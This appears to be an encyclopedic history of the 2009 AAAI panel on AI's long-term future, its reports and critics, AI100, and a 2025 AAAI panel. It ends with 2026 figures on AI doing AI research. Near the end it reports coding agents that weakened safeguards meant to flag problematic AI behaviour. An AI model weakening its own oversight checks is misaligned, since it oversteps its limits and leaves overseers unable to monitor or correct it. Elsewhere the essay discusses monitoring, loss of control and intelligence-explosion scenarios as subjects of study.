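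Grosz presented Horvitz's hundred-year study at IJCAI in 2015 and summarized the panel's findings. She listed disagreements among AI researchers about disruption, loss of control, and utopian and dystopian futures. Some of her list may be hindsight, since it also includes technical surprises such as deep learning (a method based on layered neural networks), which does not appear in the interim report. But McAllester's statements from 2009 support her account that researchers disagreed.

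### The *Times* article and the interim report

Most people who heard of the panel in 2009 probably did so through the *Times*. The article, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", opened with a robot that can plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody can stop, and drones that come close to killing without a human decision. The reporter, John Markoff, described scientists who were alarmed by progress in AI and debating whether to limit some research. He explained only later in the article that they mostly discounted the idea of a superintelligence and thought machines like Hal were a long way off.

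The interim report, published a month later, uses the opposite order. Horvitz and Selman began with the benefits of AI and the members' optimism, then described the members' scepticism about radical outcomes, and presented the remaining dangers as "rough edges" that research could smooth. The two accounts share much of their content, including the criminal uses of AI and the machines that imitate feelings, so they differ mainly in emphasis.

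Markoff presented the debate as being about whether researchers should accept limits, while the co-chairs did not mention that question. His version has some basis, since the charge had raised the idea of research guidelines and Horvitz had spoken to him about high-security laboratories. But no other account of the meeting describes a debate about restricting research, and Markoff probably gave the idea more prominence than the members had. The co-chairs had their own reasons for choosing a calm tone. They were reporting a recommendation to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and they noted that some panelists saw a "perception of urgency by non-experts".

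### The final report

In August 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel's final report had "not yet been issued", and the *Times* had said to expect a report later that year. The abstract of AAAI's interim report, as reprinted in 2012, contains the same statement that the final report had not been issued. That could be a leftover from the original text, but someone had revised the opening sentence, changing "convened" to "organized", and left that statement unchanged.

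The final report almost certainly never appeared. In 2016, AI100's committee, which included Horvitz, referred to "a short written report" on the meeting and did not mention a longer one. AAAI's page about the panel, which was still online in 2026, links to the co-chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and the *Times* article, but not to a final report.

The AI panel's 25 members never signed a joint statement. Its conclusions reached the public mainly through a summary by its two co-chairs, which does not include McAllester's dissent. At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, by contrast, the organisers drafted a statement overnight and asked the participants to vote on it before they went home, which made disagreements visible.

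## How the panel's design has looked since, 2010–2026

### Two objections from 2010

Bill Hibbard, who had called in 2005 for regulating the motives of intelligent machines, disliked the panel's plan to tell outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped the panel with Ray Kurzweil and the technologist Jaron Lanier as experts soothing the public.

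Hibbard conceded that people might well keep control of their machines. He worried that the machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". Machines that do what their owners want could put many people out of work, invade privacy, supply dictators with robot armies and destabilise financial markets. In the longer run, he expected artificial and enhanced minds to differ in ability far more than people do now. If a person's intelligence depends on how large a brain they can afford, and their wealth depends on their intelligence, the poor can never catch up. He wanted regulations, treaties, support for the unemployed and a public debate.

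Hibbard's criticism was partly fair. The panel had discussed privacy and hostile governments, so it had not claimed there was nothing to worry about. But the interim report left out jobs, and saying that loss of control is unlikely doesn't help someone who is worried about who will have that control. Hibbard's forecast was less well supported. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lives of children already born, reasoning that the brain is physical and technology can do anything physically possible. This supports the claim that such machines can exist, which the panel's members accepted, but not that they will arrive within that time.

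The other objection came from a commenter on a web forum, who looked for a published argument behind the panel's confidence and couldn't find one. The best reply is in AAAI's interim report, where the co-chairs explained that they were only summarising several findings ahead of the final report. One of the group's suggestions was "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", so the explanation was supposed to follow. Some members also wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was, which suggests that they didn't consider the question closed. This reply was good in August 2009, but it got weaker as time passed without a final report.

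### Selman's later account and the 2015 open letter

In his undated slides, written about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members thought developments in AI required careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Since then, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning by assuming that the program would "somehow" get a description of the world. Robots could not produce that description because they could barely see or hear. By Selman's account, even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005 that he associated with panel member Sebastian Thrun, drove "blind". Once programs could recognise objects and speech,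 researchers could connect them to decades of earlier methods. In 2007, Horvitz had called combining separate abilities very hard. Selman now expected further integration to be a "game changer".

Deep learning drove much of the improvement. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than researchers had then. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The closest thing to a reason in the interim report was the disappointing pace of progress. The advance weakens that reason, because progress sped up within five years.

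Selman gave no survey or count to support "a good fraction", and Dietterich was still doubtful about self-improvement in 2014. Researchers who did expect human-level AI also disagreed about what to do. Selman thought the field might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, since self-driving cars also need to act autonomously. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits or by having a separate AI module monitor it as it runs. Both ideas fit the panel's earlier call for research on verifying how complex systems behave.

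In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. More than 150 people signed it at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, and panel members Selman and Etzioni. Etzioni had complained that one-sided media coverage of the risks was damaging the field's reputation.

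The letter names AAAI's panel as a precedent, explaining that progress in AI had made it timely to study the benefits to society. This makes the panel sound more like the letter than it was, because in 2009 Horvitz had pointed to public alarm, and he and Selman had described progress as slow. Still, the mention shows that people who wanted more safety research could cite the panel in support, even though most of its members had doubted the radical outcomes. The institute later held a separate meeting at Asilomar, the 2017 Conference on Beneficial AI.

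### What Horvitz changed in AI100

Horvitz concluded that one study was not enough. He wrote in his 2014 memo that many of the panel's topics "would not be easy to address in a single setting", and he proposed that Stanford run a hundred-year programme. The university accepted the proposal that June.

Horvitz kept the format of a group of experts who work together for about a year and consider AI's benefits along with its risks, but a new panel would do this every five years. A standing committee with rotating members would choose each panel, could give it terms of reference, and would publicise its report. A study that depended on one AAAI president's interest could easily end with that president's term. Horvitz chose a university as the host because he thought it would be the most stable.

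Stanford also had strong programmes in law, medicine, ethics, psychology and neuroscience. The memo's list of topics is much wider than the interim report's and includes jobs, financial markets, and the use of AI to influence voters. Horvitz also planned a public archive of reports, deliberations and related materials, which the Asilomar meeting had lacked.

Several of these changes address weaknesses that were visible by 2014. A panel that meets every five years can notice a shift like the one Selman described, and a required final report makes it harder to leave conclusions without reasons. But the reassuring tone partly survived. Horvitz expected that the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had raised. The first study panel, whose summary appears in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, found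 "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody was likely to develop machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future. Unlike the 2009 finding, this one had a limited time frame, and a later panel could revise it.

AI100's participants also conceived the AI Index, a regular and more frequent source of data on AI's progress and effects. Its ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

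### AAAI's second presidential panel

AAAI returned to the subject in 2024, when its president, Francesca Rossi, who had signed the 2015 letter, set up a Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The new panel had a different task. According to *The Future of AI Research*, AAAI's page for a series of online lectures, the panel aimed to help people navigate recent changes in AI's capabilities and in how researchers work.

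The panel's report (AAAI, 2025) has 17 chapters, most of them on research topics such as reasoning, agents, hardware and evaluation. Artificial general intelligence, roughly what the 2009 panel called human-level AI, has a six-page chapter, and ethics and safety share a five-page one. Another chapter is titled "AI Perception vs. Reality", which recalls the "myths and potential realities" in the 2008 charge. Concerns about AI's long-term future prompted the first panel but were one topic among many for the second.

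| | 2008–2009 panel | AI100, as planned in 2014 | 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | AAAI | Stanford University | AAAI |
| Schedule | One study of about a year | A one-year study every five years | One study, summer 2024 to spring 2025 |
| People | 25 members | A standing committee and a study panel | 24 or 25 researchers, 15 other contributors |
| Wider consultation | None known | Ongoing communication with outside groups | 475 survey respondents |
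| Main subject | Long-term effects on society | Effects on people and society, near and far | The state and direction of AI research |
| Main publication | A short interim report | A final report from each study | A final report of 17 chapters |

The number of researchers is 25 on AAAI's lecture page and 24 in AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), perhaps because only one count includes Rossi. Both panels relied on experienced AI researchers, so the 2025 panel is open to much the same criticism, that it was made up of insiders. It was broader geographically. Its report team included Holger Hoos, who works at universities in Aachen and Leiden, whereas nobody on the first panel worked in continental Europe.

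The survey was a larger change, since the first panel's co-chairs had not said how many members shared its scepticism. A survey can show how many people hold each view, although those who choose to answer may not be typical of the field. The 2025 panel's members also explained their work in public video discussions. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced these with one on AGI.

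Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that the 2025 panel was also sceptical, this time about whether current approaches would lead to AGI. It described the panel as "hundreds" of researchers, apparently counting the people who answered the survey.

### The case for doubt in 2026

In 2009, a simple reason not to expect an intelligence explosion soon was that no project of the time could lead to a system that improved itself. Horvitz and Selman did not give this reason in the interim report, but it fits the slow progress they described. Dietterich came close to it when he later said he saw no evidence that a chain reaction was likely. By 2026 the leading AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI does.

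Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, proposed several such measures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% or less early in the year. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate rests partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic also found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured, as KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported.

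OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish a task from a researcher without further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

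METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. However, this was not a controlled experiment, as The Rundown AI pointed out in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

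The premise that no relevant project existed may have been true in 2009, at least of projects that could have led directly to self-improvement. But AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, so nobody can dismiss an intelligence explosion on that basis today. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a system able to design its own successor without people was not yet here and not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

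Whether an explosion will follow depends on whether each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the research needed for the next one. If each improvement makes research *s* times faster and the next takes *d* times as much research, the next step takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If *d* is 3 instead, each step takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work. METR's figure compares one period with an earlier one, so it can't show how this ratio will change.

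People who accept the same figures therefore disagree about what comes next. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argued that self-improvement is already in its "early-to-middle stages". AI assistance speeds up research work but does not itself supply more chips or data, and researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. On this argument, AI must have made research work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. But the same reasoning suggests that limited computing power and harder problems are already offsetting much of the gain.

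The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no sudden jump. He noted that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will keep the hard-to-specify work in between. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgment, though they credited an agent with helping to produce key insights for a recent model.

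That unevenness is closer to what McAllester expected in 2009 than to what Good expected. People now talk to computers easily, which was McAllester's first milestone, and AI speeds up AI research even though it is still weak at parts of that work. He could still be wrong about the chain reaction, since people continue to supervise the research.

The panel had also doubted there would be a large-scale loss of control. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The incident was far smaller than the loss of control the panel had in mind, but it is the kind of unexpected behaviour its members wanted researchers to study.

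Company scientists are now also discussing limits on their own work. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits to their models' measured capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", although he saw drawbacks in Pachocki's main measure. Both were taking up the question of research guidelines, which the panel had left open.
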